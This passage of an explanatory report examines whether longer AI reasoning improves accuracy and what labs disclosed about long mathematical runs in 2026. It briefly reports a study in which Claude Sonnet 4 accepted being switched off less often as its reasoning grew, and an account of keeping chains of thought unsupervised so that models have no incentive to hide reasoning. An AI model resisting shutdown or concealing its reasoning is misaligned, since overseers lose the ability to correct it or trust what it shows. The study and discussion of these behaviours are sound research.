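Compaction is the best-documented method among the leading closed models. OpenAI has described it in its Codex models since November 2025. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also compacts long sessions, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives as the reason for using it in one of its evaluations.

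DeepSeek has documented sparse attention and asynchronous training in a product, V4.1-Flash, which it has served to customers since September 2026. MiniMax and Moonshot AI have described hybrid attention and partial rollouts in models they built for use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the attention designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use similar methods. Fixed chunks and context folding are so far known only from research experiments.

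The length of the unit distance run does little to narrow down how OpenAI's system handled it. A chain of 200,000 tokens takes 178 megabytes of memory in an efficient open model, and even DeepSeek's first design would have needed only about one chip's worth. OpenAI could therefore have kept the whole chain in context, without compaction or chunks, whatever kind of attention its model uses.

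## Measurements of whether longer runs give better answers

A developer can keep a 300-page chain of reasoning in memory, but the later pages are worth generating only if they improve the answer. Longer reasoning usually helps on hard mathematics, though each further gain takes much more reasoning than the last. On some easy tasks, longer reasoning makes models less accurate. Researchers disagree about why models fail on puzzles with very long solutions.

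### The o1 curves and the logarithmic axis

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME problems against test-time compute. The compute axis is logarithmic and has no numbers. The points rise in what looks like a straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

A straight line on such a chart has the formula

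$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\log_{10} C,$$

where C is the compute, a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of percentage points gained each time compute grows tenfold. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems with 10,000 tokens each, and b is 10:

| Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Pages | Extra pages for the last ten points |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 50% | 10,000 | 15 | – |
| 60% | 100,000 | 150 | 135 |
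| 70% | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| 80% | 10,000,000 | 15,000 | 13,500 |

Each additional percentage point takes about 26% more text, which is four pages at the top of the table and nearly 390 pages at 70%.

Running a model repeatedly on the same problem produces much the same curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Accuracy again rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. As an illustration, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 22 attempts for a 20% chance of at least one success, 69 for 50% and 160 for 80%.

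The straight line for o1 is weak evidence that long reasoning beats repeated guessing. Forethought suspects that long reasoning is better, partly because o1 took so long to develop, but would want to see it produce a steeper line or a higher ceiling than repeated guessing does.

The results for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, have a similar weakness. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people, the best o1 score was 32% and the best o3 score was 88%. But the high-compute version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task and used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. The published results don't include a comparison of the two models at the same cost, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the extra compute rather than a better model.

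### How often OpenAI's models solve the unit distance problem

The most relevant measurements for runs of hundreds of pages are from the unit distance problem. OpenAI later measured how the success rate on this problem changed with test-time compute, but it published the results only as a chart, without giving the numbers in the text. According to *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, the chart shows that OpenAI's internal model succeeded only half the time, even with the largest token budget.

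A 50% success rate is high for a problem that had been open for 80 years. If the original run had a similar budget, its success was not a rare fluke. At that rate, two independent runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one proof, and five would have a 97% chance.

However, OpenAI measured this problem because a model had already solved it. The company didn't say how many other Erdős problems in the same test the model failed to solve. Epoch AI makes the same complaint about announced AI solutions in general, calling them a numerator without a denominator. We therefore can't use the curve to estimate how much a larger budget would help on a research problem that no model has solved.

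Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. The model was already generally available, according to Understanding AI. The result fits Gowers's account of difficulty, in which a short hint can replace a lot of searching.

### One long chain or many attempts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues for the idea that letting a model reason for longer can be more effective than making it larger. A developer still has to decide whether to use the extra tokens for one longer chain of reasoning or for more answers in parallel.

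Figures from o1's launch give some idea of what parallel answers can add. OpenAI compared o1's accuracy on a single answer with its accuracy when it took 64 answers and chose the most common one:

| Test | One answer | Most common of 64 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| PhD-level physics questions | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| PhD-level chemistry questions | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| PhD-level biology questions | 69.2% | 68.4% |

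With 64 times as many answers, the AIME score rose by nine points and the science scores barely changed. Voting works when the right answer is common and the mistakes are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and ten different wrong answers 6% of the time each, a vote among 64 answers will nearly always be right. But if a single wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, the vote will usually be wrong.

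Generating many answers in parallel helps more when there is a better way to choose among them. OpenAI's o1 scored 93% on AIME problems when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each and ranked them with a trained scoring function. In programming, a contest's own tests can identify a working solution. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000.

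None of these figures compares parallel answers with a longer chain at equal compute. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that comparison. The Apple researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without long reasoning, giving both members of each pair the same total number of tokens. A model without reasoning writes shorter answers, so it could make many more attempts within that total. The researchers scored both models by pass@k.

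On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the two approaches scored about the same. The reasoning models did better on AIME 2024 and led by more on AIME 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer problems needed more reasoning or the models had seen the older ones in training. People had scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. On logic puzzles, short answers did as well as long chains or better when the puzzle was easy, long chains did better at medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest puzzles.

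Pass@k favours the short answers because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even though someone would still have to pick out the correct one. The DeepSeek models also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of chain length.

Parallel answers helped even less on a task with many small steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models add up long lists of numbers and found preliminary evidence that majority voting only slightly increased the length of the lists they could handle. Writing out the working before the answer helped much more.

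The better choice also depends on how likely a run is to succeed already. A second independent attempt raises a success rate of p to

$$1-(1-p)^2,$$

which takes 50% to 75%, but 1% only to about 2%. At the largest budget OpenAI tested on the unit distance problem, doubling the budget for a single run would have to add more than 25 percentage points to beat simply running the model again. On a problem with a 1% success rate, the longer run only has to add about one point. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can reliably tell a correct proof from a wrong one.

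### Why long answers are often wrong

Several studies that Shojaee and colleagues cite found that accuracy in mathematics generally falls as the amount of reasoning grows. Models write more on harder problems and also get them wrong more often, so this finding alone doesn't show that more reasoning makes answers worse.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a model takes it twice:

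| Budget | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | ---: |
| Small | 90% right, 2,000 tokens each | 20% right, 10,000 tokens each | 55% |
| Large | 92% right, 4,000 tokens each | 40% right, 20,000 tokens each | 66% |

The long answers are wrong far more often than the short ones with either budget. But the larger budget doubles the length of every answer and improves accuracy on both kinds of problem. Anyone who looked at only one row would wrongly conclude that longer reasoning makes answers less accurate.

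Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show whether length causes errors. A model may make a mistake early and then write ten pages trying to recover, in which case the mistake caused the length. To test whether more reasoning lowers accuracy, researchers have to change the reasoning budget themselves.

Gema and colleagues used both methods. In one, they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank. In the other, they asked for more or less reasoning, either with instructions such as "think harder" and a token budget or with OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. The models followed the requested budgets only loosely, so the researchers plotted accuracy against the number of tokens the models wrote.

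### Tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues designed several tasks to elicit this effect. In one, the model reads that it has, say, an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and must answer how many fruits it has, which is always two.

Claude Opus 4 got almost all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, both when the researchers set the reasoning budget and when they let the length vary naturally. When the questions contained irrelevant Python code instead of probabilities, asking for more reasoning lowered its accuracy to about 80%. These results are good evidence that longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy, because raising the budget was enough to cause the decline.

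DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. With five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the reasoning budget, so the longest answers may mostly have been those where its reasoning was already confused. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the probability version and became more accurate with a larger budget on the Python version.

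In the chains that the researchers could read, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distracting details. The models had similar trouble with familiar wording. One question mimics the birthday paradox, a well-known puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models tended to recognise the paradox and apply its mathematics. Adding more distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, probably because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

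Another task was to predict students' grades from real data on their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Adding eight or sixteen examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely fixed this.

On logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, how reasoning length was related to accuracy depended on whether the researchers set a reasoning budget. When the models chose their own length, the longest answers were less accurate for all three models that Gema and colleagues examined most closely. With a set budget, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse, then recovered as its reasoning grew longer, while o3 did better with more reasoning on the largest grids.

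Longer reasoning also changed answers to some questions that have no correct answer. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed acceptance in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most. For o3, acceptance rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

Most of these findings concern questions that look harder than they are, and the largest reasoning budget was about 16,000 tokens, or 24 pages. The same researchers found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests with extended reasoning. The study therefore gives good reason not to use the highest setting for everything, but it provides little evidence on whether continuing to reason for 200 pages helps on a research problem.

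Training may also be able to stop longer reasoning from lowering accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound did much worse when it reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning left its results erratic. After training that also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1%, but that peak came at only 35–40 tokens, or about two sentences.

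### The Illusion of Thinking and the replies to it

Shojaee and colleagues' puzzle experiments drew more attention for the failures on the hardest puzzles than for the comparison at equal compute. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size.

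A simulator also checked the candidate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with one to four disks, its candidate solutions tended to get worse or fluctuate as the chain went on. With five to seven disks they got slightly better, and with eight or more they were almost never right.

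Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero past a certain puzzle size. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, even though most attempts were well below the token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Small, steady errors could produce this sharp fall on a chart that adds one disk at a time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move stays the same, the model's chance drops to 25% for nine disks and 6% for ten. Such errors wouldn't explain why the models wrote less.

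*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Each move takes about ten tokens to list, so a 64,000-token response has room for the solution with twelve disks but not thirteen. One model said it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. It would be a mistake to score such answers as failures of reasoning.

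But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well short of the token limit, and suggests that they stopped early. That may explain some failures, but others look more like ordinary mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, although it made more than 100 correct moves with ten.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They were nearly always right, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. The models evidently knew the method, and Shojaee and colleagues had already found that supplying it didn't help, so the difficulty was carrying it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

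The most clear-cut error concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the experiment included such cases and marked every answer wrong. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition. With N pairs and a boat for k people, a solution exists only if

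$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k-1.$$

For k = 3, the limit is five pairs. Puzzles above the limit have to be excluded, but they don't account for all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves.

The experiments found real failures in the models of early 2025, but the suggestion of a fundamental barrier now looks much less plausible. Within a year, OpenAI's model had produced a long, correct argument on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years.

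### How a model's mistakes affect its later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. If "crane" is 42 and "plumb" is −17, the total is 42 after "crane" and 25 after "plumb". The model doesn't have to plan or know any facts.

Without written reasoning, nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 steps. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would have stayed above 50% until about step 69, but accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on.

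To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written themselves, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on step 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests difficulty with long contexts, while the largest models remained nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

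Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family stayed about as accurate at step 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than a likely continuation. But the system had also deleted their reasoning from earlier steps, so they had less history in context at each new step. Removing the history helped ordinary models too, whereas telling them to check their answers didn't fully stop earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy.

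This experiment placed the wrong answers in earlier turns of a conversation. In a single 300-page chain, a mistake on page 40 and the reasoning behind it can both still be in context on page 200, so the Qwen3 result doesn't rule out self-conditioning within one long chain.

Another experiment did test execution within one response. Sinha and colleagues gave the model all the words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even very large models couldn't get beyond six words. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, and the strongest models of 2025 went further. If errors are equally likely at every step, we can also estimate how rarely each model made one that it didn't correct:

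| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Estimated steps per uncorrected error |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 540 |

At GPT-5's rate, a chain of 4,000 such steps would have about a 66% chance of ending with the right total. But looking up a number and adding it is much easier than a step in a research proof. A model can also add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, so the task doesn't force it to depend on a long sequence of earlier results, as a proof can.

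## What developers have disclosed about their longest runs

Most of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested were publicly available, but the longest known runs came from unreleased models, so nobody outside the developers can repeat them. Almost all the evidence about how these runs were produced comes from the developers' announcements, which usually give one or two figures for tokens, hours or cost. Other quantities can often be calculated from these figures with simple arithmetic.

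### RLSlow and the rule about unsupervised reasoning

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, traces the company's reasoning models to a research project called RLSlow. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI first became convinced it could scale up training for reasoning models when it saw the project's results in mid-2023, more than a year before it launched o1. He doesn't say how large the model was, what problems it was trained on or how long its chains of thought became.

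According to the essay, OpenAI's training rewards the outcome of the reasoning and leaves the chain of thought itself unsupervised, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. DeepSeek did much the same with R1-Zero. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI penalises length. A per-token penalty, like the one DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, depends only on how much a model writes, so OpenAI could use one and still call the chain unsupervised.

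Pachocki admits that the rule is getting harder to keep. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The problem is greatest for teams of agents, because their messages to each other are part of their reasoning.

### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Scientific American reports that this was the minimum score for a gold medal and that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and gave no answer to the sixth.

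Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and divides a session equally among the problems could write 270,000 tokens on each, or about 400 pages in one chain of reasoning. So the time limit would have allowed runs of hundreds of pages as early as 2025. Neither company published how much its system wrote.

Google said more than OpenAI about the structure of its runs. It said its entry, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI described its entry only as a general-purpose reasoning model. The two systems may therefore have used their tokens quite differently, even though they got the same score.

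### First Proof

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 11 mathematicians released them on February 5, 2026, and gave everyone about a week to solve them. OpenAI tried all ten with a model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), researcher James R. Lee says the training aimed to make the model think more rigorously, so that it could think continuously for many hours and remain confident in its conclusions. Closed developers rarely say publicly that they train models for long runs.

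Early on, the model solved problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The submissions therefore came from several versions of the model.

The runs also involved some human help. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After experts commented on a proof, staff sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify it. Staff also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

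This last step makes the score hard to interpret. OpenAI believes that at least five of the ten proofs are probably correct. Suppose the model had a 20% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. With three attempts per problem and a perfect judge, it would solve

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

of them, or about five out of ten. A model with a 50% chance per attempt would get the same score from a single try at each. The judges weren't perfect either, since OpenAI first thought its proof of problem 2 was right and later accepted that it was wrong.

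OpenAI acknowledged that this process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. It published all ten attempts and an appendix of prompts meant to simulate its exchanges with the model. First Proof's organisers have since required anyone entering the public track to submit the complete transcript and a record of the cost or the number of tokens, according to aichats in *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*.

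### The unit distance run

OpenAI reports that people were much less involved in the unit distance run three months later, working only on the exposition of a proof that already existed.

Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", which means that people didn't steer it towards the answer in a conversation. OpenAI hasn't said how many times the model tried each of the Erdős problems in its test, so there may also have been failed attempts.

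OpenAI gave no cost for the run. PulseAugur's *OpenAI model disproves 80-year-old math problem for under $1000*, a machine-written news summary, doesn't explain where its figure came from. A single chain would have cost far less at public prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for its GPT-5.6 Sol model in July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum. At that price, 200,000 tokens cost $6 and 900 pages cost about $18. If the run did cost close to $1,000, it must have included much more text than one chain, or the unreleased model must be much more expensive to run.

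### Ten results for about $2,000

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found on long-standing open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates.

Willison (2026) took this sentence to mean less than $2,000 for each result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* cites press reports that took it to mean less than $2,000 for all ten. The second reading fits OpenAI's wording better, because OpenAI refers to the total number of tokens for "these problems".

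OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced price cuts for two smaller models from July 30 but left Sol's price unchanged. Sol's output price fell from $30 to $20 per million tokens only on August 21, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms. The $30 price therefore still applied, so $2,000 buys at most 67 million output tokens.

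| How to read the $2,000 | Most output tokens per result | Pages |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Total for all ten results | 6.7 million on average | 10,000 |
| Cost of each result | 67 million | 100,000 |

These are ceilings because input costs money too. At the old rates, Sol's customers paid $5 per million input tokens, or $0.50 for cached text. If an agent calls a tool 100 times and rereads 100,000 cached tokens each time, the rereading adds $5 to the bill, nearly as much as writing a 300-page chain.

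Even the lower ceiling, 6.7 million tokens, is far more than a public model could hold in one chain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a limit of 128,000 output tokens per response and a context window of 1,050,000. Writing 6.7 million tokens would take at least 53 responses and fill the window more than six times. Unless the runs used much less than the ceiling, or the internal model had far higher limits, OpenAI must have used parallel attempts, compaction or several agents. It hasn't said which. noze found that the repository for the Lean proofs lists Codex as the framework and one week as the elapsed time, but those entries may describe work on the formal proofs rather than the search for the arguments.

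OpenAI's model generated the mathematical arguments, people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI also released the model's account of how it reached each solution.

The $2,000 figure covers only problems the model solved. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success, and he also wanted to see the prompts. If the model failed on nine problems for every one it solved, at the same cost per problem, each result would cost ten times as much.

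An informal replication suggests that the results didn't depend on a special setup. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, the public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, working autonomously from a generic prompt and without the internet. But Alpöge knew from OpenAI's announcement that a model could solve all ten problems, while anyone choosing problems before the announcement would also have had to run the model on problems it couldn't solve.

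### One procedure on 4,000 problems

OpenAI disclosed more about its failures in October. It had given about 4,000 problems to the newer internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof, and on October 6 it released 722 manuscripts. OpenAI sorted these into 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

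Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems posed gives 9.3%, the closest any laboratory has come to giving a success rate for research mathematics on this scale. The figure is rough because some families contain only partial progress, and a family may not match exactly one problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) adds that OpenAI released no data on which problems the model couldn't solve. We therefore can't tell whether it failed mostly on the famous problems or throughout the list.

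According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Pro is the company's most expensive tier for individual users. If three hours of Pro thinking were one chain at 50 tokens a second, it would come to 540,000 tokens, or about 810 pages. The true number could be several times higher or lower:

- Pro may run several chains at once. With eight of them, three hours would produce 4.3 million tokens.
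- The comparison is of compute, not time. If the internal model needs twice as much compute per token as the Pro model, the same compute produces half as many tokens.
- An average can hide a wide spread. Nine results that took one hour each and a tenth that took 21 hours also average three hours.

The three-hour average is also per result. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, OpenAI used 12,000 hours of Pro-level compute in total, or about 32 hours per family of results. That is still little compute for research mathematics, but the 32-hour figure is more useful to anyone deciding whether to try such a search.

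Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a line of that prompt telling the model to solve the problem in full even if it was open. Such an instruction may matter more than it seems to, because some models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments stopped long before they ran out of tokens.

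Exceptions to the procedure include a proof about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, which is a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. People also edited the write-up of the zeta result to make it easier to read. Both proofs are among the most important results in the release, so the usual procedure of one agent with one prompt may not have produced the headline results.

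The Lean files show that a proof is correct, but not how many agents produced it or which attempts failed. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Engadget, therefore argues that people should treat claims about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results.

OpenAI could have supplied more evidence without releasing the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped set up, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind their results. At launch, OpenAI disclosed its average compute but not its prompts or the compute used for individual problems. It released reasoning summaries for ten of the 372 families. The advisers had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems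 on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop its tools.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The same model had already produced a much larger run. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that this can happen when a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it.

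According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on September 1, when staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI had started training a new model four days earlier, and it assigned agents running that model to all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could send messages within their group. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample.

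Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In response, OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler solution in their prompts. OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

The groups explored different approaches. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in follow-up prompts. The successful group had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

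OpenAI puts the Navier–Stokes effort at about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Dividing these totals gives a rough picture of what each agent did:

| Average | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Tokens per agent | 130 billion ÷ 10,000 | 13 million |
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 | 270 |
| Tokens per message | 130 billion ÷ 2.7 million | 48,000 |
| Tokens per second for each agent | 13 million ÷ 88 hours | 41 |

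On average, each agent wrote about 19,500 pages and sent a message every 72 pages. GPT-6 Astra's context window holds far less text than that, so unless the internal model has a much larger window, most of what its agents wrote must have dropped out of their context. The messages were probably one way of preserving important information.

The averages assume that 10,000 agents wrote all of the text and worked from start to finish, and neither is likely. The total may include text from groups that failed, and OpenAI moved many agents to the problem only after the Euler result. If that left the full group about 38 hours, each agent would have needed to average 95 tokens a second, which is within the range of current commercial models. The estimate of 13 million tokens per agent is therefore plausible, but an agent that joined late may have written far less than one that started on the first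 day.

This run was long in a different sense from the unit distance run, because the equivalent of 195 million pages was the combined output of all the agents, and each could have written only a tiny fraction of that in sequence. The messages let an agent build on a result that another had reached hours earlier, which ordinary parallel sampling doesn't allow. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes a smaller case, in which 64 subagents proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, in just under an hour. At 50 tokens a second, no subagent could have written more than 180,000 tokens, or 270 pages, in that time.

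People had more influence on the Navier–Stokes run than on most of the October results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions are fair. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the mathematical ideas may all have come from the agents. But staff chose which problem deserved more resources, and staff and Codex between them chose which ideas to spread. In Gowers's terms, these choices are hints, but outsiders can't judge how large they were because OpenAI hasn't published the prompts.

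Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the run's cost in the millions of dollars. Across all the problems it attempted in this effort, the company used about 300 billion output tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million of that.

OpenAI hasn't reported what happens when a single agent tries the Navier–Stokes problem with a large budget. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether solving the problem required thousands of agents or they mainly made the search faster. The October results show that a single agent using the same model could solve many other hard problems.

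### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more figures about its mathematical runs than its main competitors, though those competitors have made some comparable statements. Anthropic's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 rests on a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The company says an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. Anthropic also gave a cost and part of its prompts for earlier work in which Claude looked for weaknesses in cryptography. According to Willison, the company spent $100,000 on tokens and told the model it wanted hard findings rather than easy ones.

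Google DeepMind has moved from Deep Think's parallel solutions to teams of agents. Its proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, came from a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 and guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. His guidance seems closer to that of OpenAI's staff in the Navier–Stokes effort than to the single prompts of the October release.

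### OpenAI's runs compared

| Case | Kind of run | Human input | Compute disclosed | Record released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Several attempts by versions of one model | Suggested strategies, requested clarifications, chose among attempts | None | All ten attempts and sample prompts |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | One shot, with no search scaffold | Edited the exposition with Codex | A chart of success rate against compute | Proof and abridged trace |
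| Ten results, August 2026 | Not stated | Prepared manuscripts with the model | About $2,000 at Sol prices | Manuscripts, Lean proofs and the model's narrations |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 10,000 agents exchanging messages | Moved agents, supplied the Euler solution, spread ideas using Codex | 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens | Proof and Lean version |
| October 2026 release | Mostly one agent and one prompt | Little in most cases, more in a few major ones | Average of about three hours of Pro thinking | 722 manuscripts, Lean proofs for some, ten reasoning summaries |

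OpenAI gave its most detailed compute figures for Navier–Stokes, but it released no trace or summary of the agents' reasoning. For the unit distance run, it released an abridged trace but no token count. Outsiders do not have both the full text and the exact length of any run.

### What the laboratories have not published

DeepSeek and MiniMax have published many details of how they train their open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not done so for the models behind their longest runs. The main gaps are these:

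- The length of training rollouts. No developer of a leading closed model has published limits like the ones DeepSeek gave for R1-Zero.
- The reward for a proof. Pachocki says that OpenAI optimises outcomes, and Lee says that it has trained for rigour. Neither explains whether a formal checker, a trained grader or the model itself decides that a proof is good.
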